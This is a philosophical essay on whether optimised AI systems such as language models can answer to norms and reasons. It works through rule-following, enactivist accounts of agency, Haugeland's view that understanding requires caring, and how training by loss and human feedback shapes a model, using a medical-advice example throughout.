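# Whether an optimised system can answer to reasons, or whether this takes a subject with something at stake

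## Norms that bind from within, and systems shaped by optimisation

A norm is a standard by which something can be correct or incorrect, not merely usual or unusual. Traffic laws, the rules of chess and the standards of good evidence are all norms. Some bind a person only from outside. A driver may think a speed limit is silly and obey it because of the police. Others seem to bind from within. Someone who sees that one of her beliefs is false takes it to be wrong even if nobody objects. Philosophers disagree about what a thinker must be like for a norm to bind her from within. Some say she must have something at stake, such as her life or the things she cares about. Others say it is enough to recognise reasons, or to have the right history. The disagreement bears on present AI systems because they are produced by optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal workings to improve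 its score on some measure.

Suppose a language model, a program that continues text, is giving medical advice to a patient with high blood pressure. It drafts a recommendation for a drug that raises potassium, although the laboratory report in her records shows that her potassium is already too high. It then writes that this result rules the drug out, and recommends something else. We would ordinarily say that the model noticed a conflict and corrected its mistake. Both verbs assume that the model made the change because the draft was wrong, and what would have to be true for that to be the case is in dispute.

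The correction has other possible explanations. In the model's training text, a high potassium value may often come shortly before a sentence that withdraws such a drug. The people who rated the model's answers may have preferred those in which it corrected its own errors. A junior doctor could strike out the same line for an equally poor reason, such as her supervisor having done so last week, and the corrected page would look the same in every case.

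### Four relations to a norm

A system conforms to a norm when its behaviour matches what the norm requires. Conforming to some norm is easy because any stretch of behaviour matches infinitely many of them, as Boghossian (2008) observes in *Epistemic Rules*, a paper on reasoning by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the standard illustration, which comes from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has so far added only numbers below 57. Her sums fit addition, but they fit equally well an invented function, "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past sums therefore cannot settle whether 68 + 57 should come to 125 or to 5. The same difficulty arises with the medical model. Its behaviour fits the rule "withdraw a drug when a result counts against it", but it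 also fits "withdraw a drug when a result has an H beside it", the letter that many laboratories print next to high values.

A thing can be assessed by a norm without following it. In *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, Vaesen (2006) uses a pen to distinguish such norms from expectations. Someone who drops a pen may say that it ought to fall, but this "ought" only expresses an expectation. Nobody would call the pen bad if it hung in the air, whereas a pen that releases no ink on paper is a bad pen. An expectation can also conflict with a norm. The owner of a car whose lights were on all night expects it not to start, but still judges that it ought to. People too can be assessed by norms that play no part in what they do. In Boghossian's example, Nora bets all her money on 36 because of a hunch. She follows no rule, but her belief that 36 will come up is still irrational.

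A system follows a norm only if something inside it encodes the norm and explains its behaviour. Boghossian's example is a policy of answering every email on receipt. A person follows this policy when her acceptance of it is her reason for replying. If a malicious scientist had programmed her brain to reply at once, because *he* accepted the policy, she would conform to it without following it. Boghossian allows a weaker version for mechanisms. A calculator has in some sense internalised addition, and this explains its answers, but addition does not make those answers reasonable from the calculator's point of view. "The calculator does not act for reasons," he writes, and he treats the point as obvious. Perhaps it is, but intuitions about calculators do little to settle the harder case of a system that writes out grounds for its answers.

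It is also unclear what it takes for a person to accept a rule. Boghossian doubts that anyone has explained this. If acceptance is an intention, and thoughts get their meaning from further rules, then accepting one rule depends on already accepting others, and acceptance remains unexplained. If acceptance is only a disposition to behave in some way, the account faces Kripke's objections. Boghossian thinks one can reject the assumption about thoughts, but he still has a worry about the whole picture of rule-following that he cannot resolve. So anyone who says that a machine does not "really" accept a rule is applying a standard that nobody has managed to state even for people.

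Answering to a norm takes more than following it. A system answers to a reason when it does or believes something because a consideration supports it, and is open to correction if the consideration turns out not to support it. A roulette player who thinks black is due after a run of reds is following a rule, and the rule explains his bet. But he answers to reasons about the wheel only if the fact that past spins don't affect the next one could change his mind.

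Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, draws a related distinction between actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable and actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He says that infants, dogs and rats are capable of the first kind, acting intelligently and responding to reasons, but never knowingly. His human example is Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. There are reasons why a kiss should console him, but she has to work them out afterwards, as she would for a stranger's behaviour. She then carries on, partly because she now finds it reasonable. Butterfill requires the agent to care whether her action is reasonable, though reasons need not be at the front of her mind. She cares about this in the way an honest person cares about integrity, which shows in how she pursues her goals and is not itself one of them. He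 admits that most philosophers recognise only one kind of purposive action.

A thermostat falls partway along this scale. It usually conforms to the norm "heat the room when it is below 20 degrees", its owner can call it faulty when it does not, and its setting explains when the boiler comes on, so it follows the norm in the calculator's thin sense. But it does not answer to the norm, because it cannot treat any fact about the room as counting against its own reading. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) describes the norms of such devices as derived from a designer or a user. The same device can therefore be broken for one purpose but not for another.

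A chess program is more complex. Its code determines which moves are legal, it scores positions, and a deeper search can replace the move that a shallower one ranked best. One could call this openness to correction within a very small domain. But the program can revise only its assessment of what wins, so nothing on the board could lead it to ease off against a child who is learning the game.

The disputed case is the bacterium that swims towards sugar. It can fail to climb the sugar gradient, whereas it makes little sense, as Barandiaran and Egbert remark, to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. They hold that the bacterium follows norms of its own, because its metabolism determines which conditions it can survive in and its swimming tends to bring it back to them. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reply in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* that this confuses a norm with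 a disposition. Their example is Manolo, a heavy smoker whose doctor warns him of lung disease. He is still disposed to light up whenever he sees a cigarette, but a norm now holds him back. They argue that a bacterium has no such norm to restrain its dispositions, and that nobody is in a position to correct it.

### Being right and seeming right

This reply draws on an argument of Wittgenstein's. He imagines someone who tries to keep a diary of a sensation that only she can know. She writes "S" when she has the sensation and resolves to write "S" whenever it returns. If she means by "S" whatever she is now having, no later "S" could be a mistake. In that case, Wittgenstein writes, "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and talk of correctness has lost its point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the problem is that the same sensation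 would have to supply both the meaning of the sign and the test of whether the sign applies. The entry rejects the common reading that the argument is about bad memory, though it concedes that every reading is controversial. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* reduces the reasoning to two premises: any possible language needs a distinction between what is right and what seems right, and a private language cannot draw one.

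The point applies beyond diaries, because a standard that was met whenever it seemed to be met would not sort anything into correct and incorrect. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open who has to be able to draw the distinction. When a thermostat's sensor sticks at 22 degrees in a freezing room, the owner can tell that the reading is wrong, but the thermostat can't. For a norm to bind from within, the system itself must in some way be able to treat how things seem to it as possibly mistaken.

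Heras-Escribano and colleagues go further. They doubt that anyone could tell "it is correct" from "it seems correct to me" without a history of correction by others, and they conclude that norms are social institutions. They use Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2 but answers "1004" when his teacher asks for 1000 + 2, and insists that he is going on as before. Without anyone to correct him, he can always find an interpretation of the rule on which he was right. This conclusion can be challenged, because people can also discover some mistakes without being corrected by others. A castaway who eats a berry she thinks is safe and falls ill can learn that it only seemed safe, with no one else around. A defender of the social view would have to say that she already had the idea of a mistake from her earlier life among people.

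The physician's case shows what it takes to answer fully to a reason. She can conform to good practice by luck, and a colleague can assess her prescription whatever she had in mind. She can also follow a hospital checklist without understanding it. When she answers to the reason, she strikes out the drug because high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm and the drug would raise it further. Suppose the laboratory then calls to say that blood cells burst in the tube, releasing potassium and making the reading falsely high. She reconsiders, because she was concerned with the patient's potassium, and the reading was only evidence of it.

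The model conforms to the norm, and anyone can assess it. It may also follow the norm, if some internal process that checks drugs against results explains the change. As for whether it answers to reasons, its revision presents the earlier text as mistaken, so it at least outwardly distinguishes being right from seeming right. A system that responded only to the letter H would do the same. The message about the burst cells would distinguish such a system from one that responds to the evidence, because the letter is still on the page when the evidence has gone. A model that handled the message well would have passed a fair test of sensitivity to reasons, though on some views of norms it still would not answer to any.

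### Constitutive norms

Several of those views rely on constitutive norms, which apply to something simply because of the kind of thing it is. The rule that bishops move diagonally is one, since someone who moves the piece however she likes is no longer playing chess. A speed limit is not, because people drove before there were speed limits. Barandiaran and Egbert mention a more serious candidate, in the spirit of Kant: truthfulness is a norm of speech because communication would be impossible if everyone lied all the time. Many philosophers hold that belief is subject to such a norm, so that a false belief is faulty as a belief.

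If that is right, the norm needs no outside enforcer, which is why the idea attracts people who want to explain how norms bind from within. But a constitutive norm binds only things of the kind it defines, so the question about the medical model becomes whether its draft expresses a belief or makes an assertion at all, or is only a string of words that a reader can take for one.

A condition of correctness is also distinct from an "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following, nearly everyone agrees that meaningful words have conditions of correct application, so "blue" is correct of a US postbox and incorrect of a ripe tomato. Philosophers disagree about whether these conditions prescribe anything to a speaker or only classify her uses as correct or incorrect. On the second view, one can accept that the sentence "this drug is suitable" was false of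 the patient but deny that, in producing it, the model did anything it ought not to have done.

### How training shapes a language model

Engineers build a language model in stages. It begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, with random starting values. A training program feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program then computes a loss, a measure of how badly the network predicted the token that actually came next:

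$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. If the network assigns the true token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the sum, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

The adjustment itself is gradient descent. For each parameter the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

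$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeated over an enormous body of text, these steps produce a network that continues text fluently. They reward matching the text, so a false sentence scores well if it is what people would have written next. The score at this stage therefore measures how usual a continuation is rather than whether it is correct, though the two overlap wherever people mostly write what is true.

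To turn the network into an assistant, engineers commonly train it on sample answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$, such that the difference in scores predicts the human choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

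If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ have equal scores, the predicted split between them is even. If one leads by two points, it is predicted to receive about 88 per cent of choices. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, it can replace the reward model.

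An answer about a patient's potassium can score well on any of these measures and still be false. Raters can prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences.

All of this happens in training. The company ordinarily fixes the model's parameters at release, and the model then processes the patient's records by repeatedly calculating probabilities for the next token from the text so far. That calculation contains no loss or reward. When the model removes the drug from the draft, nothing scores the change, and nothing in the network has to represent a score. (Some products do generate several answers and use a reward model to pick one, and companies train later versions on new data, but the network can run without either.) So the fact that reward shaped the model does not show that it corrected the draft *in order to* earn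 reward. That might still be true, since a network could have learned to represent what raters like because doing so improved its score. Researchers would have to look for such a representation in the network in question. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, maintains that systems trained by human feedback cannot be responsive to norms at all. This is a claim about the finished system, so a description of how it was trained is not enough to support it.

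### Four senses of stakes

Philosophers who say that a norm can bind only a subject with something at stake do not all mean the same thing by it.

The most basic stake is continued existence. An organism, unlike a stone, falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. Barandiaran and Egbert quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, for whom living involves "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all". A bacterium's existence is at stake when it searches for sugar. The medical model has nothing comparable at stake in the potassium result, since its parameters stay unchanged on disk whether the advice is good or bad.

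Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. On many accounts it depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On these accounts, survival can be at stake where welfare is not, because a bacterium can survive or perish without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. What someone cares about can differ from both her survival and her welfare. A physician who stays at her post in an epidemic risks her life and comfort for patients who matter more to her than either. She also has a standing among others. If her colleagues find out that she ignored a laboratory result, she could lose their trust, her licence, and her right to have her word taken on the next case.

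The six main views on where binding norms come from differ in which of these they require.

| View | Stake that it requires | What this is for the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Norms begin with living things | Continued existence | A body that her own metabolism has to maintain |
| Norms need a subject who cares | What one cares about | The patient, and getting the medicine right |
| Norms come from self-government | What one cares about, as part of one's conception of oneself | Being a doctor whose conduct she can endorse |
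| Norms come from holding one another to account | Standing among others | Her right to be believed |
| Selection and training are enough | None | |
| Reasons bind any thinker | None | |

Welfare has no row of its own in the table. It is relevant mainly to care, because some philosophers think nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, while others see no contradiction in caring without feeling.

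The two views that require no stakes do not automatically imply that machines can answer to reasons. Vaesen describes philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy as realists about norms, who hold that a fact gives someone a reason by its own nature, whatever she wants. On this view, the potassium result would count against the drug even for a doctor with nothing to lose. But Vaesen also reads Raz as holding that norms apply only to human agents and what they do. A realist who drops that restriction still has to say what it takes to recognise a reason as a reason, and whether a network with fixed parameters can do it.

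## The view that norms begin with living things

Enactivists tie norms to the most basic stake, continued existence. Their school of cognitive science explains minds by the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, rather than by the processing of internal representations. They start from a description of what organisms are, and derive from it what is good or bad for an organism, and then a standard by which its activity can fail.

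### From metabolism to a standard

The philosopher Hans Jonas set out the starting point for this view in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping its matter, an organism lasts by taking in food, rebuilding itself and expelling waste. It therefore does not depend on any particular piece of matter, but it can never stop needing more. In a later essay, which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) quote in *Defining Agency*, Jonas contrasted organisms with artefacts. People decide whether a clock is still the same clock after its parts have been replaced one by one, but an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

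In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) joined this philosophy to the biological theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela had earlier introduced with Humberto Maturana. On this theory, a cell is a network of chemical processes that make the components, including the membrane, that keep the network running. Kant had held that people must judge organisms in terms of purposes but cannot know what, if anything, lies behind the appearance of purpose. Many later biologists treated organisms only as if they had purposes, and explained the appearance by natural selection. Weber and Varela reply that selection concerns apparent design, whereas they mean a purpose internal to the organism, which strives to keep itself going. They conclude that organisms really are subjects with purposes and values.

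On this view, an organism consists of processes that run down unless other processes in it keep them going, so it continues to exist only if it acts. Some conditions help it to continue and others hinder it, and these are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever an observer thinks. Since its activity may or may not secure the good conditions, the organism can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organisation.

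Sugar is the usual example. Sucrose is food for a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism can break it down and use the products. An organism with different chemistry might get nothing from it, so the molecule's structure alone does not make it food. Likewise, one direction along a sugar gradient is better than the other only for something that can live on sugar.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, reaches a similar view by asking how we explain movement. A whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can lead millions of people to move to another country, though pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. He thinks agents need their own kind of explanation, with norms in place of laws and goals in place of equilibria. The difference in energy is not enough to establish this, since a spark can burn down a forest without any agent being involved.

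The step from "needed for it to continue" to "good for it" is also open to doubt. A hurricane keeps itself going and weakens without warm water, but few people would say that warm water is good for the hurricane. Hurricanes and candle flames each form a unity that interacts with its surroundings, and Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses them to ask what more an agent needs. Jonas's remark that an organism has to do something to stay in existence does not exclude them, since a flame has to draw in oxygen to keep burning.

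### Why self-production is not enough

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a related weakness in Weber and Varela's argument. Self-production is all or nothing, so a standard based on it alone distinguishes only alive from dead. By that standard, a cell running short of sugar is doing no worse than one with plenty, because both are still producing themselves. A cell might also survive many disturbances by being robust, without doing anything in response.

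Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system regulates its own states and its relation to its surroundings depending on whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive. The states within those limits form its viability region.

Suppose a cell's survival depends only on how much sugar it contains. It dies below 2 units or above 10, so its viability region runs from 2 to 10, and it burns half a unit a minute. Two such cells each hold 4 units in water without sugar, so each has (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4 minutes to live. One drifts, while the other has a mechanism that detects the fall in sugar and starts it swimming. After two minutes, with 3 units left, the swimming cell reaches richer water, where it takes in one unit a minute, for a net gain of half a unit a minute. It is then closer to death than it was at 4 units, but it is doing better because its sugar is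 now rising away from the lower limit. Two minutes later, it is back at 4 units and the drifting cell is dead.

Nothing the drifting cell does depends on its margin, though an observer could rank its states too, since 4 units leaves a wider margin than 3. The swimming cell acts differently depending on whether it is getting closer to the limit or further away. Adaptivity also separates the bacterium from the candle flame, which does nothing different when its wax runs low. It does not separate the bacterium from a thermostat, which regulates too. Di Paolo's account therefore still needs self-production to exclude the thermostat, which does not fall apart when the room gets cold.

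### Three conditions on agency

Barandiaran and colleagues developed these ideas into a test for whether any system, living or not, is an agent. It must meet three conditions. *Individuality* requires that the system mark itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line. *Interactional asymmetry* requires that it be an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. *Normativity* requires that it regulate this activity in relation to norms of its own. They apply the conditions to five cases:

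| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

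The kitten example shows why the conditions must all be met together. The kitten's own organisation determines what temperature is good for it, but its mother keeps it at that temperature.

Asymmetry turned out to be hard to define. An agent cannot simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting although the wind carries it. Nor can it be whatever has the greater statistical influence on events, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, modulation:

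$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p = H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

$S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ that of its environment. The first two equations treat them alike, since the change in each depends on both. $Q$ stands for the conditions under which they interact, and $p$ for the conditions that the agent can alter. The third equation introduces the asymmetry, because in it the agent's own state changes $p$ during some period $T$. The diver's leg muscles put her into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose what to treat as a condition and what as a variable, which makes the asymmetry more dependent on observers than they would like.

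Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition describes an organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. The network also alters its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes. Metabolism fits this description, but the definition does not mention it, and Barandiaran and colleagues state that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk argues that groups, and people together with their devices, can also qualify, but only because they include living people.

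Habits may be a case of norms without metabolism, a possibility explored in a later computer model. The model connects the sensors and motors of a simple simulated robot through a medium that changes with use. When the robot passes through some combination of sensing and moving, the medium becomes more likely to steer it the same way again, while unused traces fade. Some patterns of behaviour therefore sustain themselves through repetition. According to an analysis of the model under the three conditions, certain structures in it count as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. The model makes clear what a norm without a metabolism could be. It is weaker evidence that anything matters to a simulated pattern, and the same doubt applies to machines built with needs.

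### The verdict on trained systems

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models. They find that a model fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails the asymmetry condition.

A language model does not meet the condition of individuality because it does not produce or maintain itself; people and machines outside it do. It is even difficult to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is calculating.

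For Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model fails normativity because it is not precarious, meaning that it does not have to act to keep existing, and because its training objective comes from outside its own operation. In support, they observe that models can often identify errors in their earlier output when asked, but never "realize" them unless prompted. "Never" is too strong. The model that withdraws the potassium-raising drug does so before anyone has objected, and models trained to write out their reasoning often go back on a step in this way. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss such training, and say it gives a model's output the structure of purposeful activity without the concern for success that makes an activity purposeful.

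However, their argument does not depend on the observation. Even if the model also responded correctly to the message about the burst blood cells, they could still say that it had nothing at stake in getting the potassium right. No behaviour could therefore count against their verdict, however much the model's performance improves. Enactivists accept this openly. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that how a system is organised is much better evidence of its agency than what it does.

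The result on asymmetry is mixed. A model responds to a prompt and, in Barandiaran and Almendros's picture, rolls downhill from there. But each token it produces becomes part of its own input, and engineers can add memory, planning and tools, so its output increasingly shapes what it responds to next. In the medical case, the draft the model has just written is part of what leads it to withdraw the drug.

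Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, are more favourable to reinforcement learning, a field Sutton helped found. They distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria of success are its own, two questions that the normativity condition conflates.

Rafiee and Sutton answer no to both questions for supervised learning, in which a system learns to match answers that people have provided. A classical planning program only checks whether it has reached a goal that someone else specified. A control system, such as one that keeps a vehicle on course, continually measures how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learner can also judge an action by what it leads to later. If the way out of a maze lies behind a wall, the learner may have to move away from the exit to reach it. A controller that measured only the distance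 to the exit would count each of these steps as a failure, but the learner can discover that they lead to the exit. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that reinforcement learning "captures an important aspect of normativity", although its designers still define the reward.

Rafiee and Sutton group language models with supervised learning, as systems that imitate human text and cannot evaluate their own output without external signals. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that companies use to turn these models into assistants. Including it would not help the case for the medical model much, because the evaluation Rafiee and Sutton count is part of a system's continuing interaction and learning, and this model normally stops learning at release.

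Barandiaran and colleagues had taken a harder line, saying that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside. Rafiee and Sutton's distinction gives a reason to doubt this. A trainee doctor gets her standards from her teachers and later uses them to find her own mistakes. It would be odd to say that these standards can't bind her from within because they came from somebody else. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an individual can internalise social norms in this way, but add that her success or failure then affects her, for instance by changing her identity in the eyes of others. The external origin of a reward function therefore does not decide the case against trained systems. The enactive case has to rest on the claim that nothing happens to the system, as an individual, when it fails.

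### Whether a living cell can be wrong

Heras-Escribano and colleagues object to the whole approach in their paper *The only wrong cell is the dead one*. If the standard is survival, a living cell has met it so far, whatever it did, and a dead cell no longer exists to be wrong. The cell would then be like Wittgenstein's diarist, for whom whatever seems correct is correct.

This objection succeeds against self-production alone, and it resembles Di Paolo's own complaint about Weber and Varela. Adaptivity provides part of an answer. A cell with 4 units of sugar and falling is alive but doing badly, and it does worse if it swims into water with less sugar. It can apparently also be misled. Suppose a chemical fits the receptors a cell uses to detect sugar, but the cell cannot digest it. The cell swims up the chemical's gradient and slowly starves, having gone wrong well before it dies.

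Whether the cell itself could register the mistake depends on what controls its swimming. If only the receptors do, the cell keeps climbing the gradient, and only an observer who knows the chemistry can see the error, as with the thermostat whose sensor has stuck. But in some bacteria, swimming also depends on the state of the metabolism. Such a cell would turn away as its metabolism slowed, without any teacher or community to correct it.

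Heras-Escribano and colleagues can reply that this cell just has one more disposition. It keeps going when its metabolism runs well and turns when it does not, but it never treats its earlier course as a mistake. This reply is hard to dismiss. The enactive account shows how a standard can arise within a system and how the system's activity can be sensitive to it, but for a norm to bind from within, the system must also recognise the norm's authority. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how a system can respond to its own norms when these depend on the organisation of the whole, and how to treat a reflex, which benefits the organism but runs independently of the rest of it. An enactivist may say that recognition grows out of regulation in more complex creatures. Even then, the explanation of why a norm binds the physician would have to rest on something the bacterium lacks.

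### Staying alive and believing truly

The norms of survival also differ from the norm of truth. Suppose that a deer flees at every rustle, and that one rustle in a hundred is a wolf. Fleeing uses a little energy, while staying put when a wolf is there gets the deer killed. By the standard of survival, the deer may do well to flee every time. But if it believes each time that a wolf is there, it is wrong 99 times out of 100. A defender could say that the deer only takes there to be a risk, and that the risk is real. That may be the right account of deer, but the two standards would still differ, because whether a response helps the animal is a separate question from whether things are as the animal takes them to be.

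The gap is wider for the physician. Whether her belief about a patient's potassium is true makes no difference to her own metabolism, and she could be wrong about such things for forty years and remain healthy.

Enactivists reply that metabolism is only the first source of norms, because behaviour can form an organisation of its own that also needs maintaining. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that acts to preserve its identity. They use themselves as the example, as philosophers who want to make a good contribution and struggle to get the lines right. The physician's habits of reading the chart, checking the dose and doubting an odd result likewise support one another. When she is about to prescribe a drug that the laboratory report rules out, her way of practising medicine is at stake, though her life is not.

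This brings the account much closer to the standards people live by, but it accepts too many standards, including those set by bad habits. Smoking is a habit that sustains itself, so a smoker who quits has failed by that habit's standard. A doctor's habit of never opening laboratory reports could be just as stable. A bad habit can be exposed when it conflicts with a person's other habits, as when a smoker wants to run, but a doctor who is careless in everything has no habits that conflict with ignoring the reports.

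Norms that come from social life can require truth where survival and private habit do not. A hospital ward depends on reports that colleagues can trust, so a doctor who reports carelessly puts her place there at risk, and her colleagues can test the blood again instead of relying on her confidence. But social norms can still fall short of truth, because a whole ward can trust a badly calibrated machine. Everyone would then be wrong about the patients' potassium, yet no one's habits or standing would be under threat as long as relying on the readings caused no trouble in their work.

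If habits can be a source of norms, a system needs patterns of activity that would disappear if it stopped performing them, but it doesn't need a metabolism. The closest equivalent in a language model is a style or plan that tends to continue through a conversation because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. But this lasts only as long as the text does, and it leaves the network unchanged. The simulated robot's habits fade when it stops performing them, whereas the medical model's tendency to check drugs against laboratory results is stored in fixed parameters and would be the same after a year without patients.

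## The view that norms need a subject who cares

A doctor's stake in getting a patient's potassium right may lie in what she cares about, if not in her own survival. The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that understanding anything requires a stake of this kind. In 1979 he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025) maintains in *Haugeland's understanding* that this is still the trouble with language models.

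### Caring as a condition of understanding

The remark comes from "Understanding Natural Language", an essay about what a computer would need to understand ordinary English. Haugeland argued that a piece of language makes sense only as part of a larger whole. A chess move makes sense only given the rules and the moves before it. Understanding "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" takes some knowledge of what people do with wet coats. A clue in a mystery novel depends on a plot that the reader has to guess at in advance. Finally, some passages depend on what the reader is like, which Haugeland called existential holism.

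Haugeland illustrated this view with a story, reproduced in *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes. A woman had a pet rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness, so to choose the right one, a translator has to see that the woman is embarrassed. Haugeland thought that this takes a reader with a sense of self that matters to her and that events can compromise.

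As a prediction about translation, this has not held up. Language models now choose the bashful word easily. Lemelin grants that they also handle rules, common sense and plots, and reports that ChatGPT correctly explained why the raincoat, and not the bathtub, was wet. Training on text by people who have felt embarrassed seems to be enough for choosing the right word, even though, as far as anyone knows, no model has felt embarrassed itself.

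In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) separated two claims that his earlier essay had combined. He distinguished a "poor substitute" argument, that computers will never even act as if they understood, from a "hollow shell" argument, that they would not understand however well they acted. He compared these to the complaints that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine, and that it would not be wine whatever it tasted like. He thought the "poor substitute" argument much more likely to succeed, but language models have since undermined it. His followers therefore have to rely on the "hollow shell" argument, and must explain what caring is, apart from acting as if one cared, and why a machine could not care.

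### The scientist and the impossible result

Haugeland wanted to know how anyone can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves. He worked out his mature answer in the essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) and summarised its main idea in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis.

His account starts from constitutive standards, such as the rules of chess. In a science, the basic laws are the standards, and they rule out some results that one can imagine. People also need everyday skills for recognising what is in front of them, such as seeing which piece is on which square or reading a set of scales. These skills have to be independent enough of the standards to produce a result that the standards forbid, because otherwise no observation could count against anything.

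Suppose a chemist weighs a sealed flask at 100 grams and lets its contents react. According to her theory, the mass cannot change, but the scales now show 98. If she simply wrote down the number and moved on, her theory would not really exclude anything, because she would be content to hold it alongside a result that contradicts it. Haugeland says someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts could not be a scientist.

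If she does care, she will probably suspect the measurement first. She recalibrates the scales and looks for a leak. If she finds a crack in the glass, the conflict disappears, because the reading was accurate but the flask was not sealed. If the flask is sound and other laboratories also get 98, she can try changing part of the theory. If every change fails for years, she has to consider giving up the theory, and perhaps the field built around it.

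Any of these responses can also be a way of avoiding correction. A chemist who blamed the scales for every reading that conflicted with her theory would keep the theory whatever happened in the flask. One who dropped a theory at the first conflicting reading would never find out whether the theory or the scales were at fault. In both cases, there would again be no way to tell what is right from what seems right to her. To be open to correction by her experiments, she has to refuse to live with the conflict, keep the theory long enough to locate the fault, and be ready to abandon it if it keeps failing. Haugeland calls this attitude commitment.

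Haugeland distinguishes two levels of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility is caring whether theory and observation agree, which usually takes a chemist some time and may require an awkward retraction. A deeper kind is facing the possibility that she will have to give up the whole enterprise, as scientists do in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis. She then risks her understanding of who she is. "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" Haugeland asks in a passage that Lemelin quotes. He calls this responsibility because nobody can meet it by following the field's rules more carefully when those rules are in doubt.

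On this account, caring is not enough on its own. An astrologer may be devoted to astrology, but Haugeland thinks astrologers, unlike scientists, do not put their claims at risk. The chemist's commitment is connected to the truth because it exposes her to results she does not control.

Henry Jackman, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, objects that Haugeland gives the skill of applying constitutive standards priority over the skill of recognising particular things, and so comes close to treating objectivity as a matter of convention. The chess example illustrates the worry, because players invented the standards for rooks, whereas nobody invented potassium. Haugeland can reply that chemists, unlike chess players, may find that the world will not fit their standards whatever they do. That difference is real, but it makes objectivity depend more on how the world behaves, and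 less on the chemist's commitment, than he usually suggests.

### Why anything matters to a person

Haugeland took his idea of commitment from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger's term for the kind of being that humans have is Dasein, and he held that Dasein's own existence is an issue for it. Unlike a stone, a person has to live as someone in particular, and what she does helps determine who she will be.

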